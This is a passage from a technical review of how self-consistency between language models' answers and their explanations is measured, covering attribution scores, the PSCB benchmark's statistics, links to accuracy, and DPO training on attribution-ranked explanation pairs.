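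Ranks also discard the sizes of the attributions, which may matter. *BayLIME* (2020), which proposes a more stable variant of LIME, points out that a rank-based measure can't distinguish two explanations that order the features identically but weight them differently. If a third explanation had the attributions (100, 3, 2, 1), its Spearman score would be a perfect 1, although word 1 has 94% of the total influence on the explanation and only 53% on the answer. Its cosine score would be 0.89, which reflects some of the difference. As a compromise, *BayLIME*'s own comparisons weight the variation in each feature's rank by the feature's importance.

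### The Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank

To compare the measures at scale, Admoni and colleagues built the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank (PSCB). They took four sets of multiple-choice questions with four or five options each:

- ECQA, with 10,882 commonsense questions
- ARC-Easy, with 5,197 school science questions
- ARC-Challenge, with 2,590 harder questions of the same kind
- CODAH, with 2,776 commonsense questions that people wrote to be difficult for language models.

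LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B each answered every question and wrote five explanations of each answer. To make the five differ, Admoni and colleagues sampled tokens at random with a moderate temperature of 0.7 (lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly). They sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. They then scored each explanation against the answer. Each entry in the bank contains a question, an answer, five explanations and six attribution vectors.

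In the version published in July 2026, Admoni and colleagues report 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations, but they seem to have counted everything twice, once for LIME and once for LIG. The four datasets contain 21,445 questions. With two models and two attribution methods, that makes 85,780 answers and 428,900 explanations. Without the double counting, there would be about 43,000 different question-and-model pairs, still far more than the 100 examples per task on which Parcalabescu and Frank tested each model.

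In one entry, a question about sailing, the 3B model chose option D, "windy", and the tokens "sails" and "windy" influenced this answer most. The best of its five explanations scored 0.25 by Spearman. It relied on the same words and gave the correct reason, that wind fills sails. The worst scored 0.08, and its emphasis shifted to "calm seas", which doesn't explain how a sailing boat moves.

Admoni and colleagues present this as evidence that differences in Spearman scores reflect meaningful differences between explanations. It is suggestive, but it is one example that they selected, and its gap of 0.17 is smaller than the average gap of 0.25 for that model and dataset. The example is also convincing mainly because the better-scoring text is more plausible to a reader, and they say elsewhere that people can't observe self-consistency by reading an explanation. A fairer check would test whether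 readers who don't know the scores notice the same shift in emphasis across many pairs of explanations.

### The case for Spearman

Their main argument is statistical. These are the average scores, multiplied by 100, for the 8B model's explanations on ECQA with LIME:

| Measure | Worst of five | Mean | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 7.70 | 8.18 | 8.67 |
| Spearman | 5.07 | 18.47 | 31.76 |

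The gap between best and worst is about 1 point for cosine and almost 27 for Spearman. Admoni and colleagues also ranked each question's five explanations from worst to best by score and plotted the distribution of scores at each rank. The five Spearman distributions were clearly separate, while the cosine ones largely overlapped. They conclude that Spearman is more sensitive to explanation quality and that its wider range makes it a more informative training signal.

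The spread alone doesn't support the conclusion, because sorting separates scores whatever they measure. If we give each of the five explanations a random number between 0 and 1 and sort them, the lowest will average 0.17 and the highest 0.83, so even random scores would seem to discriminate well between explanations. The overlap for cosine is just as ambiguous, since it only means that scores vary more between questions than among the five explanations of one answer.

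One can estimate how much spread chance would produce. If an explanation's ranking of $m$ tokens has nothing to do with the answer's, its Spearman score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m-1}$. The best of five such scores will exceed the worst by about 2.33 standard deviations, if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. For a prompt of 77 tokens, the expected gap is

$$\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{76}}\approx 0.27$$

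which is the gap in the table. For 60 tokens it would be 0.30, and for 100 tokens 0.23. A short question with its options and instructions is probably somewhere in this region.

The explanations' rankings are clearly not pure chance, because their average score is 0.18 rather than 0. But a tendency common to all five explanations would raise all their scores together and leave the gap between them much the same. So we can't tell from the data whether some explanations of an answer are more consistent with it than others, or whether all are equally consistent and their Spearman scores differ by chance.

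The other results don't settle the question either. Across the two models and four datasets, the average Spearman score ranges from 0.11 to 0.22, but the gap between the best and worst scores stays between 0.25 and 0.27. Accidental variation would explain a nearly constant gap more easily than real differences in quality, which would have to be about as large for science exams as for commonsense puzzles. But accidental variation should shrink as questions get longer, and there is no obvious sign of this.

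Cosine depends mostly on the largest attributions, so its range of only 1 point suggests that the words with the most influence on the answer had much the same influence on all five explanations. Most of the Spearman spread would then come from the order of the remaining tokens. These could include important words whose attributions were small next to a few very large values, in which case Spearman detects a difference that cosine misses, but they could equally be articles and commas, whose order matters little.

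A narrow range of scores is not necessarily a defect, either. Parcalabescu and Frank found that when a model explained the same answers again, the wording of the explanations changed but the influence of the question's words stayed almost the same. If explanations of the same answer draw on the question in nearly the same way, a good measure should give them nearly the same score.

Admoni and colleagues describe the standard metric as failing to distinguish explanations, but the cosine they tested differs from CC-SHAP in more than the attribution method. It compares attributions for the total log-probability of each text, without weighting output tokens equally as CC-SHAP does. A few output tokens that depend strongly on the question can therefore determine the result, as in the example of "wind" and "boat". We don't know whether CC-SHAP's own scores would have been as tightly bunched on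 the same explanations.

### The weight of trivial words

Spearman's formula treats all tokens alike, so a comma that drops ten places in the ranking lowers the score as much as a decisive noun that does the same. Most questions have only a few words that matter and many that don't. The unimportant words have attributions clustered near zero, so tiny changes in their values can reorder a large part of the ranking.

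*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One attribution method gives "great" a value of 1.00 and the other words values rising from 0.01 to 0.06. Another gives "great" 0.80 and the other words values falling from 0.06 to 0.01. The two methods agree on what matters, that "great" decides the sentiment and the other words are negligible, but Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is −0.43. Spearman's correlation would be −0.25 and cosine similarity 0.995.

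They recommend Pearson correlation, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. In their example it is 0.99. For the four-word question above, the correlation is 0.44 for explanation A and 0.75 for explanation B, which ranks them in the same order as cosine similarity. They argue that relative importance matters more than the exact order, and that a measure should tolerate small amounts of noise in the attributions. They add that ranks are also unstable at the top of the list if the most important words have similar values.

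Their evidence comes from comparing attribution methods on two small text classifiers and four datasets. For every pair of distinct methods, Pearson showed more agreement than Kendall's tau. For one classifier on film reviews, for example, the agreement between Integrated Gradients and a SHAP variant was 0.94 by Pearson and 0.68 by Kendall. Some of this difference is an artefact, because Kendall's tau usually gives a lower number than Pearson for the same data. Expecting the methods to agree also doesn't make the higher number more accurate. The Rashomon example is the better argument because the right verdict is clear in that case.

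The problem may be milder in practice. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares the importance that image classifiers give to different regions of a picture. It avoids Spearman for its main results because Spearman treats all gaps between neighbouring ranks as equal and may over-penalise small changes between nearly tied regions. The trends were similar with Spearman, though, and Pearson was only slightly more stable. But that study averaged the ranks over whole datasets before correlating them, which removes much of the noise, whereas PSCB scores each explanation separately.

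A sensible version of Spearman might rank only the tokens whose attributions clearly differ from zero, or give important tokens more weight. Either change would keep the main advantage of ranks, that one very large value can't determine the result. It would also show whether the wide spread remains once trivial words stop contributing to it.

### Repeating the attribution

LIME samples randomly, so a second run on the same explanation would give a different Spearman score. The size of that difference is the most direct evidence of how much of the spread in scores is noise, but nobody appears to have measured it for language models' explanations of their own answers. Admoni and colleagues ran LIME only once on each text.

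Parcalabescu and Frank came closest to scoring the same explanations repeatedly. They ran their tests three times on seven models, using 100 examples of a task about sentences that defy common sense, and CC-SHAP varied much less than the other tests. However, the models wrote new explanations for each run. The figures were also averages over the 100 examples, which vary only about a tenth as much as individual scores. An average can therefore be very stable even when individual scores are nearly useless. This matters because PSCB uses individual scores to choose the best of five explanations.

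Other researchers have repeated attributions without scoring explanations. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* repeated them for a language model's response to a single short prompt. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines almost exactly the required test, but for images of documents. It runs LIME several times on the same image with the same settings, computes the Spearman correlation between every pair of runs, and takes the average. An average near 1 means LIME's ranking is repeatable, and a low average means the ranking depends heavily on which random versions of the image LIME drew.

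PSCB probably contains a fair amount of this noise, since Admoni and colleagues used only 500 samples. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) examined LIME's instability on three text classifiers with 1,000 to 7,000 samples, and assumed some instability even when the text was unaltered.

The experiment would rerun LIME once on the best and worst explanations of each of 500 answers, whose Spearman scores on ECQA average 0.32 and 0.05 for the 8B model. If the original scores were accurate, the new averages would again be about 0.32 and 0.05. If the differences were all noise, both groups would average about 0.18, the overall mean. Averages of 0.25 and 0.12 would mean that half of the gap was noise. The experiment would need 1,000 LIME runs, compared with roughly 257,000 for the bank, and would take about 17 hours on one machine even at a minute per run.

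LIG involves no random sampling, so repeating it on the same text gives the same scores. Any difference between two explanations' LIG scores therefore comes from the texts themselves, although it may be a difference in how the commas rank.

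## What the scores show, and why they do not track accuracy

Attribution scores provide little evidence that more accurate models explain their answers more consistently, though some other measures of explanation quality do improve as models become more capable.

### The survey of 11 models

Parcalabescu and Frank made the first broad comparison in 2023. They tested eleven models. One was GPT-2, and the other ten were base and chat versions of LLaMA 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral with 7 billion, and Falcon with 7 and 40 billion. The base versions were trained only to continue text, while the chat versions were trained to follow instructions. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because many of these models performed close to chance.

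Chat models mostly scored higher than base models. On three of the five tasks (natural language inference, ambiguous pronouns, and spotting the sentence that defies common sense), the chat version had the higher CC-SHAP score for its post-hoc explanations in 13 of 15 comparisons. Both exceptions involved the larger Falcon model. On inference, for example, Mistral scored −0.08 as a base model and 0.18 as a chat model. Part of the gap may arise because a base model prompted with "why?" will not necessarily write an explanation.

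Larger models were more accurate, but Parcalabescu and Frank saw no trend in consistency between 7 and 40 billion parameters. They concluded that they could neither detect nor exclude a relation between size and consistency. On the same three tasks, the larger model of a family had the higher CC-SHAP score in 9 of 12 comparisons, the lower score in 2, and the same score in 1. This is only a hint of a relation, because many of the differences are tiny and each score averages only 100 examples.

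The relation with accuracy is just as unclear. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and CC-SHAP is about 0.5 on inference, 0.2 on pronouns and 0 on common sense. With so few models, even 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The common-sense task is the most informative of the three because accuracy varied most there. LLaMA 2 13B chat got 94% right and scored 0.02 for consistency. Falcon 7B chat got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, and had the highest consistency score, 0.12.

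How consistent a model appears also depends on the test. When Parcalabescu and Frank combined all their tests and tasks, the base LLaMA 2 7B ranked as one of the two most consistent models, although its CC-SHAP score was negative on all three of these tasks. They advise caution about this ranking because it averages over very different tests.

### Right and wrong answers in PSCB

PSCB allows a more direct comparison between the same model's explanations of its right and wrong answers. The table gives Admoni and colleagues' average Spearman scores with LIME, multiplied by 100. The last column gives the corresponding difference for cosine similarity.

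| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference | Difference (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 8B | 71.1% | 18.6 | 18.2 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| ECQA | 3B | 65.9% | 22.3 | 22.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8B | 87.0% | 12.4 | 13.0 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 3B | 81.9% | 19.8 | 19.3 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 77.6% | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3B | 68.7% | 18.5 | 18.4 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
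| CODAH | 8B | 83.4% | 19.8 | 20.9 | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| CODAH | 3B | 75.5% | 19.2 | 19.9 | −0.7 | +0.7 |

The differences are small, even compared with the variation between questions, and some are positive while others are negative. Judging by the standard errors that Admoni and colleagues report, a question's average score typically lies about 8 points from the overall mean. The largest Spearman difference, −1.1 on CODAH, is nearly three standard errors from zero and may be real, but there explanations of wrong answers scored higher, which is the opposite of what was expected.

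Suppose someone trusted only the answers with above-average scores. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 8B model's accuracy on those answers would be about 72% on ECQA, compared with 71% overall, and about 82% on CODAH, compared with 83% overall.

The comparison between the two models is less straightforward. On ECQA, the 8B model is more accurate than the 3B model, but its average Spearman score with LIME is lower, at 18.5 against 22.3. It is tempting to conclude that the larger model is more accurate and less consistent. However, the order depends on how one measures consistency, as the averages for the test questions show:

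| | ECQA, 8B | ECQA, 3B | ARC-Easy, 8B | ARC-Easy, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, Spearman | 18.2 | 22.5 | 12.0 | 20.7 |
| LIME, cosine | 8.1 | 1.5 | 14.2 | 6.1 |
| LIG, Spearman | 42.5 | 36.7 | 45.6 | 43.2 |
| LIG, cosine | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

We can't tell from these scores whether the 3B or the 8B model is more self-consistent. On both datasets, the 3B model is more consistent according to LIME with Spearman and LIG with cosine, while the 8B model is more consistent according to LIME with cosine and LIG with Spearman. The LIME and LIG results seem to describe slightly different sets of answers, because the untuned 8B model got 70.3% of the ECQA test questions right in one and 67.0% in the other. But the order changes even between Spearman and cosine with the same attribution method, so different answers can't fully explain the disagreement.

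Harder questions do not clearly lower consistency either. The 8B model's accuracy drops from 87% on ARC-Easy to 78% on ARC-Challenge. Its Spearman score with LIME falls from 12.4 to 11.5, while its cosine score rises from 14.2 to 16.1. The 3B model shows the same pattern.

### Why a model can have one without the other

A self-consistency score measures how well a model's answers agree with its explanations, without using the correct answers. Correcting an error in ECQA's answer key would therefore change the model's accuracy but not its consistency score.

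Consistency and accuracy are defined separately, but they could still be correlated. A model that is guessing might be swayed by the order of the options and then base its explanation on something else in the question, which would make wrong answers less consistent. But a misleading word may lead to both a wrong answer and its explanation, making the two consistent, especially since the second prompt includes the wrong answer and asks the model to justify it. Both probably happen, and the definition of consistency doesn't determine which is more common.

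All four combinations of accuracy and consistency are possible. Suppose four models receive the question "Which planet is hotter: (A) Mercury, the closest to the Sun, or (B) Venus, with its thick atmosphere?" The right answer is Venus, because its atmosphere traps heat.

| Model | Answer | Main influence on the answer | Main influence on the explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Venus | "thick atmosphere" | "thick atmosphere" | right and consistent |
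| 2 | Venus | "(B)" | "thick atmosphere" | right but inconsistent |
| 3 | Mercury | "closest to the Sun" | "closest to the Sun" | wrong but consistent |
| 4 | Mercury | "(A)" | "closest to the Sun" | wrong and inconsistent |

Models 1 and 2 might both write that Venus is hotter because its atmosphere traps heat. This reason does not explain model 2's answer, because model 2 tends to choose the second option whatever the question. It would presumably get the question wrong if someone swapped the options.

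Models 3 and 4 might also write the same explanation, that Mercury is hotter because it is closer to the Sun. Model 3's explanation reveals a real misconception, and someone who corrected that misconception could expect a better answer. The same correction would do little for model 4, because its answer never depended on the distance to the Sun.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about faithfulness. An explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong, and such an explanation can help people audit the model and correct its errors.

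A self-consistency score is therefore not evidence of whether an answer is correct. At best, a reader who can't check the answer independently could infer from a high score that the stated reason is the one that mattered, but they would still have to judge whether that reason is any good.

### How far the independence goes

Admoni and colleagues conclude that self-consistency is "orthogonal to prediction accuracy". Their data rule out a strong link between the Spearman score and correctness for these two models and four datasets, but not a weak one.

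Noise is one reason the scores do not track accuracy. It tends to lower Spearman scores, and averaging over thousands of questions does not correct this. If noise in LIME's attributions halved every score, a true difference of 1 point between right and wrong answers would appear as half a point.

The comparison also mixes different questions. The questions a model gets right are generally easier than the ones it gets wrong, and they may differ in length or vocabulary. Longer questions could change the Spearman score whether or not the answer is correct, which could hide a real link or create a false one. It would be better to sample many answers to the same question and compare the explanations given for right answers with those given for wrong ones. Admoni and colleagues sampled five explanations per question but only one answer.

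The multiple-choice format may also help explain why the scores do not track accuracy. Wrong options are part of the prompt, and question writers usually make them tempting, so the model can find some support for them in the text. When a model answers freely, it can invent a name or date that has no basis in the prompt. The explanation would then share much less with the answer, and consistency might be linked to correctness.

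Finally, two models of 3 and 8 billion parameters say very little about size. Studies with other measures have covered a much wider range.

### Measures that improve with ability

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They also applied one of their measures to closed models. They used the word-insertion test, with 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets, including ECQA. Every measure rose with task accuracy, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones of the same family.

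One obvious objection is that larger models might just write longer explanations, which mention more words of every kind. Siegel and colleagues separate two rates to deal with this. Let $h$ be the share of influential insertions that the explanation mentions, where an influential insertion is one that changes the predicted answer. Let $f$ be the share of the other insertions that it mentions. Longer explanations tend to raise both. If there are $k$ influential insertions for every uninfluential one, the correlation between influence and mention is

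$$r=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h-f)}{\sqrt{(kh+f)\,\bigl(k(1-h)+1-f\bigr)}}$$

Suppose a model's concise explanations have $h=0.5$ and $f=0.1$, and its comprehensive ones have $h=0.9$ and $f=0.5$. If half of the insertions are influential, both styles have a correlation of 0.44. But influential insertions are rare, and on the common-sense task only 1.4% of insertions changed the prediction of Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba. At that rate, the correlation is 0.15 for the concise explanations and 0.09 for the comprehensive ones. Concise explanations can therefore score higher when influential insertions are rare, although neither style is obviously more faithful.

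To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues asked each instruction-tuned model for explanations of several lengths, plotted $h$ against $f$ for each length, and took the area under the resulting outline. This measure, F-AUROC, is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about influence and 1 if they match it perfectly. The model in the example would score 0.78. F-AUROC was more closely related to accuracy than their other measures, so verbosity does not seem to explain the trend.

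The test itself may still partly explain the trend. Qwen first answered "neutral" on whether a teacher warning her students to be quiet was trying to have her class enjoy the trip. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed its answer to "contradiction", and the explanation mentioned the word. The change is reasonable, and almost any sensible explanation would mention its cause. In another example, calling a building "greyish" moved Qwen from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment" on whether a man was outdoors. The explanation did not mention "greyish", as would be expected, since the word is no reason to think that anyone is outdoors.

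A more capable model presumably makes more sensible changes and fewer arbitrary ones. Its score would then rise even if it had learnt nothing about its own workings and merely gave the reason a person would find plausible. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and warn that on natural tasks a competent model may face no conflict between plausible and faithful explanations. An attribution score gives no direct credit for mentioning the sensible word, which may be one reason it doesn't follow accuracy in the same way.

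Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether an explanation helps an observer to predict what the model will do next. They described a case to a model, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and collected its answer and explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

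$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

Here "accuracy" means how often observers predict the model correctly, not whether the model is right about the patient. For Qwen3 32B, explanations raised it from 71.2% to 81.4%, which is 35.6% of the possible improvement.

Scores across the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. In the Qwen3 family, they rose with every increase in size, from 11% at 0.6 billion parameters to 29% at 8 billion and 36% at 32 billion. Google's open Gemma 3 family went from 18% at 1 billion to 37% at 4 billion, then stayed at about 34% for the two larger models. Closed models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 34%. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size helps up to a modest level of capability, then matters little.

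This may explain some of the disagreement between studies, since a survey with many very small models will find a stronger trend than one without them. It also fits the idea that these measures partly reward clear writing. A very small model may write a muddled explanation that doesn't help anyone predict the model's behaviour, even if the explanation depends on the same words as the answer. CC-SHAP and the PSCB scores would not penalise that explanation for being unclear.

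One of the seven datasets consists of moral dilemmas about a self-driving car, which have no answer key. When staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women, GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men, which conflicts with its earlier explanation. Even quite capable models can therefore be inconsistent on questions where accuracy is undefined.

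### A split by correctness in entity resolution

Teofili and colleagues provide the closest parallel to PSCB's comparison of right and wrong answers, and include a version of the same 8B Llama. They studied entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records, such as two listings for a camera, describe the same thing. They gave ten datasets to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Along with its answer, each model gave a number for the importance of every field or word in the records, instead of a prose explanation.

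To test these numbers, the researchers removed the features the model had rated most important, in steps from 10% to 90%, and tracked the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed matches and false ones. Their faithfulness score is the area under the resulting curve. A lower score is better, because removing features that matter should lower performance quickly.

Models with high accuracy sometimes had low faithfulness scores. On a dataset of restaurant listings, all three models had a perfect F1 score of 1. Yet for importance ratings of whole fields, Llama's faithfulness score was 0.04 when its prompt included worked examples and 0.90 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. On an artificial dataset whose records had over 100 fields, ChatGPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.99 but some of its lowest faithfulness scores, between 0.61 and 0.69.

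For ChatGPT-5 and Llama, the faithfulness scores for right and wrong predictions were within 0.05 of each other. With a plain prompt, Claude's score was 0.47 lower, and so better, for right predictions than for wrong ones. The gap was 0.48 with step-by-step reasoning, and adding ten worked examples to the prompt reduced it to 0.09.

The large gap for Claude may partly come from the measure, because F1 depends on the true labels. If the model has misjudged a set of record pairs, its F1 score on them starts at zero, and removing the features responsible for the mistakes may raise it. A good explanation of a mistake could then look unfaithful. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a fault in the measure should also affect external attribution methods, which compute importance by altering the records. Teofili and colleagues scored Claude's predictions with those methods too, and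 found almost no difference between right and wrong predictions.

Llama 3.1 8B shows almost no link between correctness and explanation quality in either study, even though the studies use different tasks, explanations and measures. Claude does show a link, but it largely disappears when the prompt changes. The independence that Admoni and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on which models they tested. Repeating their comparison on a much stronger open model would be the natural way to test this.

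## How attribution scores become training data for preference optimisation

Admoni and colleagues tried to raise self-consistency by sorting explanations into better and worse ones by Spearman score, then training the models on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it is easiest to understand as a rearrangement of that method.

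### Reward and the penalty for change

In the older method, people compare pairs of texts that a model wrote for the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher numbers to the texts people prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its texts earn higher rewards. If reward were all that mattered, the model might drift towards strange texts that the reward model overrates, or write the same high-scoring text every time. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed copy of the starting model, called the reference model:

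$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{y}\sim\pi}\bigl[r(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to text $\mathbf{y}$ after prompt $\mathbf{x}$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, and $r$ is the reward. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over texts generated by the model being trained. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence.

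This problem has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one average and rearranging turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(\mathbf{x})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})=\frac{1}{Z(\mathbf{x})}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})\,e^{r(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})/\beta}$$

where $Z(\mathbf{x})$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nothing we do to $\pi$ changes $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. The ideal model starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the text's reward.

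Suppose only two explanations are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the ideal model writes the explanation with reward 1 73% of the time. With $\beta=5$ this falls to 55%, and with $\beta=0.1$ it rises to 99.995%.

### The DPO loss

In practice nobody can compute $Z$, because it covers every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the formula for the reward instead:

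$$r(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})}+\beta\log Z(\mathbf{x})$$

The last term is the same for every text written for one prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one text's reward from another's. The difference is all we need for the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that text $\mathbf{y}_c$ beats text $\mathbf{y}_r$ as $\sigma(r_c-r_r)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Substituting the formula for the reward, and putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, gives the loss for one preference pair:

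$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\mathbf{y}_c\mid\mathbf{x})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{y}_c\mid\mathbf{x})}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\mathbf{y}_r\mid\mathbf{x})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{y}_r\mid\mathbf{x})}\right]\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_c$ is the chosen text and $\mathbf{y}_r$ the rejected one. Each log-ratio is the text's SLP under the model in training minus its SLP under the reference model, so it measures how much more likely the text has become since training began. DPO needs no reward model, and the model doesn't have to generate new texts during training. The loss has no separate penalty term for divergence, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model introduces the penalty implicitly.

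### What an update does to each text

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two log-ratios. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\mathbf{y}_c\mid\mathbf{x})-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\mathbf{y}_r\mid\mathbf{x})\bigr]$$

Training moves against this gradient, pushing the chosen text's probability up and the rejected text's down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 at the start, falls towards 0 as the model shifts towards the chosen text, and approaches 1 if the model shifts towards the rejected text instead. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without this weighting, its summaries of forum posts degenerated into repetitions of the word "when".

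The loss depends only on $\Delta$, so it doesn't determine whether either text becomes more or less likely. Log-ratios of +0.2 and −0.1 give the same loss as −1.0 and −1.3, although in the second case both texts have become less likely. Two explanations of the same answer also tend to share much of their wording. The gradients from the shared wording partly cancel, so the model learns mostly from the differences.

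### From a question to a preference pair

DPO doesn't require human judgements. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to decide which of two film reviews was more positive. Admoni and colleagues instead take the labels from the attributions of the model they are training. For each training question, PSCB already contains the model's answer, five explanations of it and the six attribution vectors used to compute the explanations' Spearman scores. The highest-scoring explanation becomes the chosen text and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected text, while the other three are not used in training.

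DPO then trains on all the pairs for 10 epochs (passes through the data), with the original model as the reference. The prompt in the loss contains the question, the model's answer and the request for a reason. Training therefore acts directly on explanations and affects answers only as a side effect.

No person judges the explanations, and no step checks whether the answer is right or the explanation sensible. The 8B model gets 29% of ECQA questions wrong, so in roughly that share of its pairs, both explanations would justify a wrong answer. This follows from the aim of improving consistency, since an explanation can be consistent with a wrong answer.

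Admoni and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training, 20% for choosing between versions of the trained model and 10% for the final test. This gave them about 7,600 training questions from ECQA and 3,600 from ARC-Easy. They trained each of the two Llama models once for each combination of dataset and attribution method, producing eight tuned models.

Admoni and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of retraining all the weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank, here 32, is the width of those matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They applied LoRA to all the main matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers, which comes to about 84 million trained numbers for the 8B model, or 1% of its size.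 Each update used 128 pairs, so 10 epochs of ECQA would take only about 600 updates.

DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair with scores of 0.32 and 0.05 has the same effect as one with 0.20 and 0.19. This undermines one of the reasons for preferring Spearman to cosine similarity, which was that its wider range of scores gives a more informative training signal. Cosine scores that differ by only 0.01 would work equally well if they ranked the explanations correctly, so the better measure for this purpose is the one that ranks them more reliably.

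The procedure also discards three explanations per question after computing their attributions. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO that learns from a complete ranking, and in their film-review experiment they formed all six possible pairs from four texts. Five explanations would yield ten pairs. But the extra pairs would have smaller score gaps, so more of them would be in the wrong order.

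### The size of β

The four combinations of model and dataset each had their own settings:

| | ECQA, 8B | ARC-Easy, 8B | ECQA, 3B | ARC-Easy, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 5.13 | 5.64 | 8.44 | 8.84 |
| Learning rate (millionths) | 4.21 | 4.65 | 9.55 | 6.32 |

The odd decimals suggest that a program searched for these values, which are unusually high for $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, and the highest value they tried was 5. In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé (2025) also trained models with DPO to give more consistent explanations, though they defined consistency differently. They set $\beta$ to 0.1.

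Suppose training has raised the chosen explanation's log-probability by 0.2 and lowered the rejected one's by 0.1, so that $\Delta=0.3$. With $\beta=5$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.5)$, or about 0.20. With $\beta=0.1$, it is $-\log\sigma(0.03)$, or about 0.68, which is only slightly below the starting loss of 0.69 for every pair. The table shows the loss as $\Delta$ grows, and the size of its gradient with respect to $\Delta$ as a percentage of the initial size.

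| Δ | Loss, β = 5 | Push, β = 5 | Loss, β = 0.1 | Push, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 100% | 0.69 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 36% | 0.68 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.20 | 36% |

With $\beta=5$, a pair has almost no further effect once $\Delta$ reaches 1, whereas with $\beta=0.1$, $\Delta$ has to reach 15 before the loss falls to 0.20. A large $\beta$ therefore holds the model near its starting point, because a small change is enough to make the loss low.

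The changes per token are smaller still. If both explanations are 100 tokens long and share the change equally, a $\Delta$ of 0.3 means that the average token's probability has shifted by 0.15%. Even a $\Delta$ of 15 requires a shift of only about 8% per token, so $\beta=0.1$ doesn't imply a drastic change to the model either. But with $\beta=5$, a tuned model would presumably write much the same explanations as before.

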